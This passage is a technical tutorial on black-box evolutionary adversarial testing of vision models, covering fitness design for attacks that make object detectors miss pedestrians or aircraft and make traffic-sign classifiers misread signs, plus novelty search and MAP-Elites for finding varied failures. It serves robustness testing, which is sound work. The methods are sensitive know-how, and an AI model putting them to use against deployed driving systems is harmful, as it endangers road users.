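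With these settings, the number falls at generation 751 instead of rising if the box is smaller than 5,000 pixels. For the 40 by 100 pixel pedestrian (A = 4,000), it falls from 50 to 40 and doesn't exceed 50 again until generation 938. A new implementation can avoid this by using the larger of the two values after generation β.

The first experiment attacked RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, on 30 random images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Compared with the same search using a fixed mutation rate, the adaptive rule changed 31.41% fewer pixels on average and reduced the L2 norm by 21.49%. It changed fewer pixels on 26 of the 30 images and produced a smaller L2 norm on 19.

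The savings were 81.96% and 64.67% on the images that Chan and Cheng call easy. They counted an image as easy if EvoAttack succeeded before generation β, while it was still mutating few pixels. The easy images are therefore those on which the adaptive rule had worked well, so the 31.41% figure is a better guide to what a tester can expect.

Chan and Cheng then attacked Faster R-CNN with the same 30 images. The search again removed all detections, but it had to change almost twice as many pixels, and only 6 images were easy, compared with 20 for RetinaNet. They also attacked a RetinaNet trained on Waymo's driving images. In 30 random scenes, the altered images stopped it from drawing correct boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

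Each mutation adds between 0.025 and 0.05 to a colour value on a 0 to 1 scale, but the published method sets no limit on the total change. The search also can't find failures that require changes outside the boxes, such as those Doan and colleagues caused with noise far from the affected objects.

### Sum, mean and maximum

The sum is one of several ways to reduce a list of confidences to a single number. Suppose the detector finds three pedestrians in the unaltered image, the threshold is 0.5, and three candidates produce the following outputs. The lowest value in each column is in bold.

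| Candidate | Reported confidences | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70, 0.52, 0.52 | 1.74 | **0.58** | 0.70 |
| C | 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 | 1.83 | 0.61 | **0.62** |

Candidate A scores best on the sum and has already removed two pedestrians. C scores best on the maximum, because every pedestrian in it is fairly close to the threshold. If the goal is to remove all three, C may be nearer to success than A, because the largest drop it still needs is about 0.12, compared with 0.40 for A.

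The mean of the reported boxes is a poor choice. If candidate B loses its box at 0.52, the mean of the other two rises from 0.58 to 0.61, so the search would rank B as worse after the detector misses another pedestrian. Dividing the sum by the number of pedestrians in the unaltered image solves this, because the divisor is then constant and the mean ranks candidates exactly as the sum does.

If missing any one pedestrian is enough, none of the three measures fits well. The fitness should then be the lowest confidence among the pedestrians, counting any that the detector no longer reports as zero. This directs the search towards the pedestrian whose detection is easiest to remove.

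### Jumps at the confidence threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, lowering a box's confidence from 0.90 to 0.51 reduces the sum of confidences by 0.39, but lowering it further to 0.49 removes the box from the list and reduces the sum by another 0.51. With softmax selection at temperature 0.1, this second step makes a candidate about 164 times as likely to become a parent, compared with 1.2 times without the threshold, so one lucky mutation can take over the population.

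The score stops changing once the detector's confidence in a pedestrian falls below the threshold. Confidences of 0.49 and 0.05 both count as zero, so the score doesn't reward lowering the confidence further. Many of the search's results will therefore be just under the threshold, where a slightly different camera image could bring the detection back.

The confidence threshold used to score an attack can also differ from the one the deployed system uses. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up to EvoAttack, counts an attack as successful when no object has a confidence above 0.9. But a car that acts on detections above 0.5 would still detect a pedestrian at 0.89, so that attack shows no failure.

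The same threshold can have different effects on different detectors. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports how often detectors that search for objects named in a text query found people in forest images with nobody in them. At a threshold of 0.25, GLIP produced about 21 false detections per image and at least one in every image. Two other detectors produced false detections in 43% and 27% of the images, and a fourth, OWLv2, produced none. At this threshold, a search for changes that make GLIP detect nonexistent people in these images would count the unmodified images as successes.

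The simplest remedy is to use two thresholds. The software reports every box above a low threshold, such as 0.05, so that the fitness keeps changing as a confidence falls below the operating threshold. The program uses the operating threshold only to decide whether a candidate is a failure. Adeniji et al. also collect boxes at a low threshold, 0.10, for their error analysis.

However, a low threshold also admits many low-confidence boxes, which can outweigh the confident detections in a plain sum. Fifty boxes at 0.06 add 3.0 to the fitness, more than three confidently detected pedestrians can add. The program therefore has to match boxes to objects before summing their scores.

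### One score for each object

ColorFD, the 2026 attack on aircraft detectors, gives each aircraft a score equal to the highest confidence among boxes with the correct label and an IoU of at least 0.3, or zero if there are none. The fitness is the sum of these scores, and lower is better.

Weak boxes elsewhere in the image no longer matter, and duplicates of the same aircraft count only once. The score also handles replacement boxes correctly, since weakening a box doesn't count as progress if an equally good one takes its place. In the example with confidences of 0.92 and 0.88, the score is still 0.88 after the first box has gone, because the detector still finds the object. The score still doesn't reflect progress on boxes that suppression hides, so a tester who can switch suppression off during the search should score the boxes before suppression.

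Separate scores also let the search combine good partial results. Suppose a parent has scores of 0.8 and 0.3 for two aircraft, and its child has 0.4 and 0.9. The child's total is higher, 1.3 against 1.1, so ordinary selection would discard it and lose its improvement on the first aircraft. ColorFD instead copies the child's squares for the first aircraft into the parent and queries the detector again. If the squares on one aircraft don't affect the other's score, the scores become 0.4 and 0.3, totaling 0.7. The algorithm keeps the combination only if its total is no higher than the parent's, and each attempt takes one extra query.

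Guo and colleagues compared ColorFD with Bbox-Att, an earlier attack that also uses differential evolution but gives each candidate a single overall score. The table shows the share of aircraft that each detector failed to find at a confidence threshold of 0.3. The guided version first tries coloured squares at many positions, then searches only the areas where the squares lower the detector's confidence most.

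| Detector | Unaltered | Noise patches | Bbox-Att | ColorFD, unguided | ColorFD, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3u | 4.7% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 71.5% | 78.9% |
| YOLOv5u | 1.5% | 2.9% | 42.5% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9% | 11.3% | 49.6% | 95.1% | 88.2% |

The low rates for noise patches suggest that covering part of an aircraft doesn't explain most of the failures. The comparison with Bbox-Att can't show how much the separate scores contributed, because the two attacks also use different patches.

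The IoU cut-off of 0.3 counts fewer boxes as failures than the common cut-off of 0.5. The pedestrian box that drifted by 20 pixels has an IoU of 0.33, so it would be a detection here but a failure at 0.5. At either cut-off, an aircraft whose only box is badly displaced or mislabelled counts as having disappeared, so the success rate combines several kinds of error.

### Lowering true positives while raising false ones

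*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) handles replacement boxes differently. Its genetic algorithm, GARSDC, tries to weaken true positives (boxes that match an annotated object) and strengthen false positives (boxes that don't) at the same time.

For each box, the program computes a margin by subtracting the score of the current label from the highest score of any other label. A true positive that scores 0.8 for pedestrian and 0.1 for cyclist, the next-highest label, has a margin of −0.7. The search favors candidates that raise the margin for true positives, to make a wrong label outscore the correct one, and lower it for false positives, to keep their wrong labels in place. These two goals each have a weight of 0.5, so the method ranks candidates by a single weighted sum, even though the paper's title includes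 the word "multiple-objective".

False boxes are meant to block replacement boxes from becoming new true positives. How well this can work depends on the detector. Many detectors suppress boxes separately for each label, so a false "cyclist" box doesn't suppress a correct "pedestrian" box at the same position.

GARSDC's results are in mean average precision (mAP), an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections across confidence levels and labels. The team's earlier attack, PRFA, changes randomly chosen rectangles. Giving it the combined score made it modestly more effective, lowering the mAP after the attack from 0.31 to 0.27 on the GFL detector and from 0.31 to 0.28 on the YOLOX detector, with almost no change in the number of queries.

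The full GARSDC method reduced mAP to 0.16 on GFL and 0.23 on YOLOX, and most of the additional gain came from other parts of the method. One of these is the initial population, which consists of two images made with the gradients of substitute detectors, instead of random noise, so the attack combines transfer with evolution. Using two different substitutes instead of one cut the average number of queries on GFL from 3,037 to 1,838. A plain genetic algorithm that searched the whole image did worse than PRFA on YOLOX, even though it started from a substitute's image.

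Across six detectors, GARSDC's final mAP was about 0.12 lower than PRFA's. GARSDC used an average of about 2,540 queries per image, roughly 1,000 fewer than PRFA's average of about 3,550. The abstract's figure of a reduction "by about 1000 times" is a mistake.

The combined score can mislead a tester who cares about only one kind of failure, because a candidate that adds several confident false boxes can outrank one that has almost removed the pedestrian. mAP falls in both cases, so the tester can't use it to tell which failure occurred. Computing the margin requires the scores of all labels for each box, which many detectors don't return.

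### Including the size of the change in the fitness

TM-EVO, the 2024 follow-up to EvoAttack, adds two measures of noise to the fitness. It minimises

fitness = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + w₃M₃.

M₁ is the sum of the objects' confidences divided by the number of objects in the original image. M₂ is the number of changed pixels divided by the number of pixels inside the original boxes. M₃ is the L2 norm of the change divided by the greater of the image's distances from an all-black and an all-white image. The weights start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

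Suppose a candidate has two objects with confidences of 0.95 and 0.91, so that M₁ = 0.93. It has changed 800 of the 40,000 pixels in the boxes (M₂ = 0.02), and M₃ is 0.01. The fitness is

0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.120.

If the confidences in the unaltered image average 0.97, its fitness is 0.097, which is better. At these weights, a candidate has to lower the average confidence by 0.09 to offset each 0.01 it adds to M₂ or M₃. Early in the run, the search is therefore more likely to favour removing noise than moving towards a failure.

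TM-EVO relies on changing the weights to correct this. Whenever the fitness hasn't improved for 10 generations, the algorithm increases w₁ by 5% and decreases the other two by 5%. The paper doesn't specify whether this means 5% of the current weight or 0.05. The three weights become equal after about 22 plateaus (at least 220 generations) in the first case and after 8 (at least 80 generations) in the second. The maximum is 400 generations, so a new implementation should specify which rule it uses.

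Changing the weights also changes the fitness of images that haven't changed. After one relative increase of 5%, the candidate above goes from 0.120 to 0.123. If the program compares new candidates with the best fitness under the old weights, this shift can make it wrongly register another plateau. It should store M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the best candidate and recalculate the fitness after each change, which needs no queries.

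After each mutation, TM-EVO tries to remove noise. It picks some of the changed pixels at random, with an initial probability of 0.3, and restores their original values. It keeps the cleaner image if M₁ is unchanged and both noise measures have improved. Restoring a pixel inside a box will nearly always change the confidence slightly, so it makes more sense to require only that M₁ not rise. Each check needs another query.

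McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues tested both algorithms on five COCO images and five from KITTI, a set of driving scenes. They attacked Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector, and ran each combination five times. Both algorithms succeeded in every run.

| Measure | TM-EVO compared with EvoAttack |
|---|---|
| Changed pixels (L0), average | 60.8% fewer |
| L2 norm, Faster R-CNN | 30.9% lower |
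| L2 norm, DETR on COCO | Almost the same |
| L2 norm, DETR on KITTI | 10.2% higher |
| Run time, Faster R-CNN on COCO | 111.9 seconds shorter |
| Run time, Faster R-CNN on KITTI | 112.4 seconds longer |

TM-EVO clearly changed fewer pixels, but on DETR it didn't make the overall change smaller. Repeating the runs showed how much the results vary by chance on the same image, but the experiment used only ten images. It also didn't test the weights and the noise removal separately, so either could be responsible for most of the improvement. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues left for later work the question of whether the altered images are still valid.

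### Weighted sums and separate objectives

With a weighted sum, the tester must decide how to weigh confidence against noise before seeing which combinations the search can find. Multi-objective search treats them as separate measures to minimize. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose candidate P has an average confidence of 0.60 with 2% of pixels changed, Q has 0.30 with 10%, and R has 0.70 with 5%. P dominates R, but neither P nor Q dominates the other, so the search keeps P and Q, and the tester can choose between them later.

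The Butterfly Effect Attack uses NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm that prefers non-dominated candidates and, among equally ranked candidates, those in less crowded parts of the trade-off. The search minimizes the L2 norm of the noise and maximizes both its effect on the detector's output and the distance between the changed pixels and the detected objects. Doan and colleagues used it to find noise on one side of a driving scene that altered detections on the other. In tests on 25 YOLOv5 models and 25 DETR models, with 16 images for each, the DETR models were more susceptible.

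The program takes each box in the clean output, finds its highest IoU with any box of the same label in the new output, and averages the results. A lower average means a larger effect on the output. If one of three boxes stays the same, one moves to an IoU of 0.33 and one changes its label, the average is (1 + 0.33 + 0)/3 = 0.44. This measure needs no confidences, so it works with label-only access, but it doesn't change when a confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.51. Spurious boxes don't affect it either. An image that adds ten false pedestrians and leaves the original boxes unchanged scores 1, the same as no effect, even though Doan and colleagues include "ghost objects" among the failures they want to find.

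With separate objectives, the search also uses some of its queries on images that cause no failure. No candidate can dominate the unaltered image, since its perturbation has an L2 norm of zero, and many slightly altered images that cause no failure will also survive. If the tester has already set a perturbation range, as a pre-deployment test requires, it is usually simpler to minimise the failure score within that range and remove unnecessary noise afterwards. Multi-objective search is more useful when the tester wants to know how the size of the change trades off against its effect.

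### A fitness function for each goal

The following scores are one way to search for each kind of failure separately. Each score except the last refers to one annotated pedestrian, and lower is better for all of them. The program should ignore boxes that it has already matched to other objects, because in a crowd a neighbour's box can easily overlap the pedestrian.

| Failure sought | Fitness |
|---|---|
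| Missed | Highest confidence of any box, whatever its label, with an IoU of at least 0.1 |
| Mislabelled | Highest confidence with the correct label minus highest confidence with a wrong label, among boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Displaced | Highest IoU of any correctly labelled box above the operating threshold, or 1 if none reaches 0.1 |
| Spurious | 1 minus the highest confidence of any box with an IoU below 0.1 for every annotated object |

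The score for a missed pedestrian includes boxes with wrong labels, so the search can't succeed by turning the pedestrian into a cyclist. The value of 1 in the third row stops the search from treating a pedestrian who has disappeared as an extreme case of displacement. The score for a displaced box changes only when the box moves, so it is the least informative of the four at the start of a search. Measuring how two failures differ requires an output descriptor separate from these scores.

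A tester can check the code with a few made-up outputs before querying the detector. Reversing the order of the boxes should leave every score unchanged. An empty list should give a missed score of 0, without a division error. Adding a near-duplicate box with a lower confidence, or 50 boxes with confidence 0.06 far from the pedestrian, should not change the missed score. Moving the pedestrian's only box 35 pixels to the right should reduce the missed score to 0 and set the displaced score to 1.

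## Finding different failures of a classifier

A search that rewards only making the classifier less correct tends to find the same wrong answer repeatedly. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels reads a 50 km/h sign correctly, with probabilities of 0.90 for "50", 0.06 for "30", 0.03 for "80" and 0.0001 for "stop". The fitness for an untargeted attack is the log of the most probable wrong label's probability divided by the correct label's, which here is log(0.06/0.90), or −2.71.

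One mutated image raises the probability of "30" to 0.12 and lowers that of "50" to 0.84, so its fitness improves to −1.95. Another raises "stop" a hundredfold, to 0.01, and lowers "50" to 0.89, but its fitness is −2.70, almost the same as before, because "30" is still the highest wrong label. With softmax selection at temperature 0.1, the first image is about 1,800 times as likely to become a parent, so the progress towards "stop" is lost and the search ends with a sign that the classifier reads as "30". A restart with new random noise will often end the same way, because it begins from the same photograph and nearly the same probabilities.

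*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) reports that search algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even with techniques that encourage variety, such as raising the mutation rate when progress stalls. *NAG* (2017) raises the same concern about a network trained with gradients to generate perturbations, which may learn just a few effective patterns if it is rewarded only for fooling the classifier. The method therefore adds a second reward for perturbations that produce different internal features.

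A tester may want to find several kinds of failure because their consequences differ. A car that reads a "50" speed-limit sign as "30" slows down, and one that reads it as "80" speeds up. A search that returns only the "30" error does not show whether the "80" error is possible.

### Failure categories

The simplest way to sort a classifier's failures is by the wrong label. Chan and Cheng, who developed EvoAttack, took this approach in Expound, their 2023 black-box algorithm for finding diverse adversarial examples. Each failure category in Expound is one type of misbehaviour, such as misclassifying an image as one specific label. Expound looks for many categories (breadth) and, within each category, for different perturbations that cause the same misbehaviour (depth). Chan and Cheng applied it to popular image datasets with several classifiers.

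A classifier's failures are easy to categorize because the tester, unlike with a detector, has a full list of categories before the search starts. For any one image, the sign classifier has at most 42 possible wrong labels, and a program can assign a failure to its category by reading one label.

When testing many images, the tester also has to decide whether to categorize failures by the correct label as well as the wrong one. A 50 km/h sign read as "30" and a stop sign read as "30" share a wrong label but are different errors. With 43 classes, counting each pair of correct and wrong labels separately gives 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible categories.

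Depth requires a way to compare perturbations. One option is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose two perturbations each move all 3,072 values of an image up or down by the same amount. If they agree on the direction for 90% of the values, their cosine similarity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and they are probably variants of one pattern. If they agree on half, it is 0. *GuidedRay* (2026), which describes a targeted attack with label-only access, averages cosine similarity over all pairs of search directions to measure their redundancy. However, cosine similarity can miss a resemblance, because shifting a fine pattern one pixel to the right may reduce the similarity to nearly zero.

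A search achieves breadth through exploration, which means trying candidates unlike those already found, and depth through exploitation, which means working further on candidates that already cause a failure. Novelty search is designed for exploration, while MAP-Elites combines both.

### Novelty search

Novelty search, which can be applied to a classifier, scores candidates by how different they are instead of by fitness. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in 2008 and describe it in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011).

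1. Query the model on each candidate and record an output descriptor, such as the list of label probabilities.
2. Measure the distance from each candidate's descriptor to those of all other candidates in the population and the archive.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest. This is the novelty score, and high is better.
4. Copy the most novel candidates into the archive.
5. Choose parents by novelty, then apply crossover, mutation and clipping as in any other evolutionary search.

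The formula for the novelty of candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. The sum printed by Lehman and Stanley starts at i = 0, which gives k + 1 terms. This does no harm if neighbour 0 is the candidate itself, at distance zero. A program that includes the candidate among its k neighbours by accident, however, averages only k − 1 real distances with a zero.

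Suppose the population already contains three images, A, B and C, that the classifier labels "30". The table compares two new candidates with k = 2.

| Image | "50" | "30" | "80" | "stop" | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| C | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| New candidate X | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| New candidate Y | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

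For simplicity, the novelty scores here compare each candidate only with A, B and C. X is another failure of a known kind and scores close to zero. Y scores about 21 times as high, although the classifier still labels it correctly. Novelty search would breed from Y, and its descendants might be the first images that the classifier labels "stop".

The descriptor determines which differences novelty search rewards. If it consists of raw probabilities, raising "stop" from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves a candidate by only about 0.01, so this progress would barely affect novelty, just as it barely affected ordinary fitness. With natural logarithms, the same rise is a move of 4.6, but so is a meaningless rise from one in a billion to one in ten million. Replacing every probability below 0.0001 with 0.0001 before taking the logarithm removes the meaningless changes and keeps the useful ones.

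With label-only access, the descriptor is just the label, and the distance between two candidates is 0 if their labels match and 1 if they differ. A candidate then has zero novelty if at least k others share its label. The score can still help preserve candidates with a rare label once the search has found them, but it can't guide the search towards a label it hasn't found.

The archive records where the search has been. Without it, a population that moved from "30" to "80" could drift back to "30" and score as novel again. Lehman and Stanley give this as the archive's purpose. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, write that in experiments in a few domains, using an archive worked better than comparing candidates only with the current population, but that the reasons for novelty search's success are still poorly understood.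 The archive requires no extra queries. With 16 candidates and 1,000 archived descriptors, each generation needs about 16,000 distance calculations, which take far less time than querying most models.

The best-known evidence for novelty search comes from mazes. In a maze with misleading dead ends, it evolved a successful robot controller in 39 of 40 attempts, while a search that rewarded getting closer to the exit succeeded in 3. Lehman and Stanley then generated 360 random mazes, and novelty search solved significantly more of them than the exit-seeking search or random selection. No method was reliable on most mazes whose shortest path was longer than 80 steps.

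These results don't carry over directly to classifiers. Novelty search did well in the mazes because moving closer to the exit often led into a dead end. A search that lowers a classifier's correctness rarely gets stuck this way, since GenAttack succeeded on nearly all undefended models by following its fitness. It is therefore doubtful that novelty search would find a first failure faster. The better reason to use it, which Lehman and Stanley also mention, is to collect all the interesting behaviours in a space.

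A pure novelty search can also spend all its evaluations on unusual outputs that are still correct. The classifier could divide its remaining probability among 42 wrong labels in endless ways without making an error. The tester can prevent this by counting a candidate as novel only if it meets a minimum standard, such as a probability below 0.5 for the correct label. Lehman and Stanley suggest restrictions of this kind for spaces with large uninteresting regions. Mouret and Clune write that novelty search doesn't work well in large descriptor spaces, although it did solve mazes with a descriptor of 400 values. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, a shorter descriptor is probably safer, such as one that merges the labels into 20 groups.

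### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, as described by Mouret and Clune, divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps only the best candidate in each. For a classifier, the obvious choice is one cell per wrong label.

1. Create some random candidates, query the model on them and place each in its cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a child from its candidate by mutation, crossover or both.
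3. Query the model on the child to find its cell and its fitness.
4. If the cell is empty or the child is better than its occupant, store the child there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2 until the queries run out.

A child competes only with the occupant of its own cell. An image classified as "stop" with probability 0.40 therefore stays in the archive even if another cell holds an image classified as "30" with probability 0.99.

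The tester has to define "best" within a cell. It could mean the highest probability for the wrong label, which favours failures that survive small disturbances, or the smallest change from the original, which favours failures that people can easily recognise.

Before the search finds its first failure, the classifier gives every candidate the correct label. If the top label determines the cell, all the candidates compete for one cell and the population shrinks to a single image. Choosing the cell by the highest-scoring wrong label, even when the correct label scores higher, avoids this.

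Cells can also record how the input changed. Combining 42 wrong labels with the quarter of the image that changed most gives 168 cells, so the archive collects different wrong labels and different changes that produce each one. DeepHyperion, a testing tool for deep learning, builds its map from interpretable characteristics of the input. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which needs no predefined map because diversity is one of the search objectives. Filling more cells takes more queries, and Mouret and Clune describe a version that starts with a few large cells and subdivides them during the run.

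*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) reviews MAP-Elites and related algorithms. Some of these replace the grid with a distance threshold, adding a candidate to the archive if it is far enough from every stored one or better than its closest neighbours. This suits descriptors that are hard to divide into cells, but slightly better candidates near the centre can gradually displace those at the edges.

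The review also notes that picking a cell at random weakens selection pressure as the archive fills. When only one cell is occupied, its candidate is always the parent, but when 168 are occupied, each candidate is the parent only 0.6% of the time. One remedy is to favour parents whose earlier children entered the archive. In experiments with a simulated six-legged robot, this did consistently better than many other selection rules, although random picking was also effective.

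Mouret and Clune warn that some cells may stay empty either because no input belongs in them or because the search failed to find one that does. They also note that a search normally can't target a particular cell, because a candidate's descriptor is known only after evaluation. A classifier with score-based access is a partial exception, since a targeted attack aims at one label. The natural comparison for MAP-Elites is therefore a separate targeted attack for each wrong label.

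MAP-Elites may have an advantage over separate searches, because an image evolving toward one label may be a better starting point for another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites produced better candidates in each cell than separate searches did.

### Evolved images that fooled a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve images from scratch for image classifiers, with one cell per label. They searched for images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, although people saw only static or abstract patterns in them. These images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because there was no original image, no perturbation range and no correct label to preserve.

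In their version, unlike the standard algorithm, each cell stored the image with the highest score so far for its label, even if another label scored higher. One new image could therefore replace the stored images in several cells at once. In the traffic-sign example, the image that raised "stop" to 0.01 would be kept as the best candidate for "stop". The classifier returns the scores for all labels in a single output, so comparing an image with every cell takes no extra queries.

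Evolution took fewer than 50 generations to find, for each digit, an unrecognisable image that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The harder test was AlexNet, which classifies photographs into 1,000 labels. Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of representing an image. Direct encoding evolves every pixel value separately, 196,608 of them for a 256 by 256 image. Pattern encoding evolves a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

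| Representation | Generations | Median confidence across the 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

With direct encoding, only 45 of the 1,000 labels reached a confidence of 99%. Pattern encoding produced confident errors for most labels in a quarter as many generations. An empty cell may therefore result from how the search represents its candidates rather than from the model being hard to fool for that label.

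Dogs and cats were the hardest labels to reach, even with pattern encoding. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the network had seen many more dogs and cats in training, so it may have been harder to fool about them. The second is that an image resembling one breed of spaniel also raises the scores of similar breeds, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, no single breed gets a high one. The second explanation matters for traffic signs too, since several speed limit signs differ by a single digit.

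### Output-diversified sampling

Random changes to an image usually have similar effects on the model's output. Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, propose a gradient-based way to make the outputs differ. Their method, output-diversified sampling, gives each label a random weight between −1 and 1 and changes the image in the direction

v = ∇ₓ(wᵀf(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(wᵀf(x))‖₂,

where f(x) is the list of the model's raw scores and w is the list of weights. If "stop" has a weight of 0.9 and "30" has −0.8, the step raises the score for "stop" and lowers the score for "30". New weights send the next sample somewhere else in the output space.

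For one defended classifier of small photographs, its outputs for images made this way were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for uniform random noise. With black-box access, the gradient has to come from a substitute model, and the target's outputs were then 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.07 for random noise. The advantage disappeared when the substitute was an untrained network with random weights.

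Tashiro and colleagues used this variety to find a single failure with fewer queries, not to collect several kinds. They added it to SimBA, which tries one pattern at a time and keeps those that help. With four substitute models, this cut the average number of queries from 909 to 242 for untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 for targeted ones. An evolutionary search could use the same directions as some of its mutations if the tester has a suitable substitute model.

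### Why counting failures misleads

Suppose a tester runs 100 searches on the 50 km/h sign and stops each at its first failure. The classifier labels the sign "30" in 96 searches, "80" in 2, "60" in 1 and "stop" in 1. Reporting "100 failures" or "four categories" would suggest much more variety than the searches found.

The effective number of categories takes the proportions into account. It is the exponential of the entropy,

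exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)),

where pᵢ is the share of failures in category i. For the shares 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.21 and the effective number is about 1.2.

| Failures in each category | Categories found | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 50, 50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 4.0 |

Downing and Bultan report both the number of failures and the number of categories they fall into in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*. They arrange failures in a confusion matrix, a table with one column for each correct label and one row for each label the model gave. Their "fault coverage" is the number of cells off the diagonal that contain at least one failure. They use random sampling at a fixed L2 distance from correctly classified images, not evolution.

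Two-hour tests around 2,000 images for each network produced 1,310 failures in 132 cells for ResNet50 and 909 failures in 194 cells for Inception-v3. Inception-v3 therefore had fewer failures, but they were more varied. These figures can't be used to rank the networks, because the two tests used different distances and image sizes.

The two measures can also rank search methods differently. Downing and Bultan compared sampling throughout the allowed region with sampling only at its edge. On the digit classifier LeNet1, edge sampling found 10,798 failures in 56 cells, while sampling the whole region found 10,665 in 57. On a second digit classifier, edge sampling again found more failures but covered one cell fewer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they show that finding more failures doesn't always mean finding more varied ones.

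A cell with one failure adds as much to fault coverage as a cell with hundreds. When Downing and Bultan tested a classifier for 58 types of Chinese street sign, one cell held 390 failures, in which the network mistook a sign with an exclamation mark for a crosswalk sign. The effective number takes into account how many failures each cell holds, but it gives little weight to rare failures, which may be the most dangerous. A report should therefore include the number of failures in each category.

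The effective number also depends on which failures are counted. MAP-Elites keeps one candidate per cell, so an archive with four occupied cells always has an effective number of 4. If every failing query in a run is counted, one successful image can dominate the result by leaving hundreds of near-identical descendants. Counting one failure per independent run avoids both problems.

### The cost of looking for every label

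The most direct way to look for all 42 wrong labels is to run 42 targeted attacks. GenAttack's median for small colour photographs is 804 queries per attack, so this would take about 34,000 queries per image. An untargeted attack needs far fewer queries because any wrong label counts as success. In experiments by Tashiro and colleagues, SimBA without substitutes needed nearly eight times as many queries for a randomly chosen label as for any wrong label.

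Some labels may also be unreachable within the perturbation range, but a failed search is weak evidence of this. Tashiro and colleagues tested a gradient-estimating attack on ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The attack produced some wrong label on 97% of images, but a chosen wrong label on only 25%. When it used output-diversified directions from one substitute model, the targeted success rate rose to 92% under the same limits, so most of the labels it had failed to produce were within the range.

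Searching for varied failures can make a particular label harder to reach. *GuidedRay* starts its targeted attack from images of the target class and looks for directions that differ from one another, but warns that increasing diversity indiscriminately may discard the guidance those images provide. A tester who needs to know about one dangerous error, such as a stop sign classified as a priority road, should run a targeted attack for it rather than rely on a novelty search to find it.

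For the rest, exploration and exploitation can alternate. Suppose a novelty search spends 2,000 queries on one image and finds five wrong labels. A second search then spends 500 queries on each of the five, starting from the stored failures and favouring perturbations with low cosine similarity to those already found. Together the searches use 4,500 queries, about an eighth of what 42 targeted attacks would use. The other 37 labels remain untested, and the report should list them as "not found" rather than "impossible".

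### Different labels, one cause

Images that receive different wrong labels may exploit the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues found that within one evolutionary run, one type of image could receive high confidence for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small dog. Those failures fill six cells but may reflect only two features that the network relies on too heavily.

Separate runs also produced different types of image for the same labels, so the same error had more than one cause. Sorting failures by label can therefore overstate or understate the number of causes.

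Merging related labels shows how much the first problem matters. Suppose 100 failures consist of 40 read as "30", 30 as "80", 20 as "60" and 10 as "stop". The effective number is 3.6. If the tester treats the three speed limits as one category, because in all of them the classifier misread the number, the effective number falls to 1.4. Both figures are correct. The first is more useful for judging the effect on a car, because the three speed limits have different consequences. The second is more useful to a developer who wants to repair the classifier, because the three misreadings may come from a single fault.

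A more direct check is to restore each failing image block by block and record which changes the failure depends on. The "30" and "80" failures probably have a common cause if both depend on changes to the first digit, but the "30" and "stop" failures probably don't if "30" depends on the digit and "stop" on the red border. Applying each perturbation to other photographs of the same sign also helps, because a perturbation that produces "30" on one photograph and "80" on another probably exploits a single weakness. The strongest evidence would come from retraining the classifier to fix one failure and seeing whether the other disappears too.

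## Defining different failures for an object detector

With a classifier, Expound and MAP-Elites can use the wrong label as the failure category, but a detector has no ready-made list of failure categories. If a street scene contains five pedestrians and the detector can find, miss, mislabel or displace each one, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible outcomes, of which 1,023 contain an error. This count ignores spurious boxes and differences between wrong labels. The tester has to decide which differences matter and write them into an output descriptor, a list of values that summarises the errors in one output.

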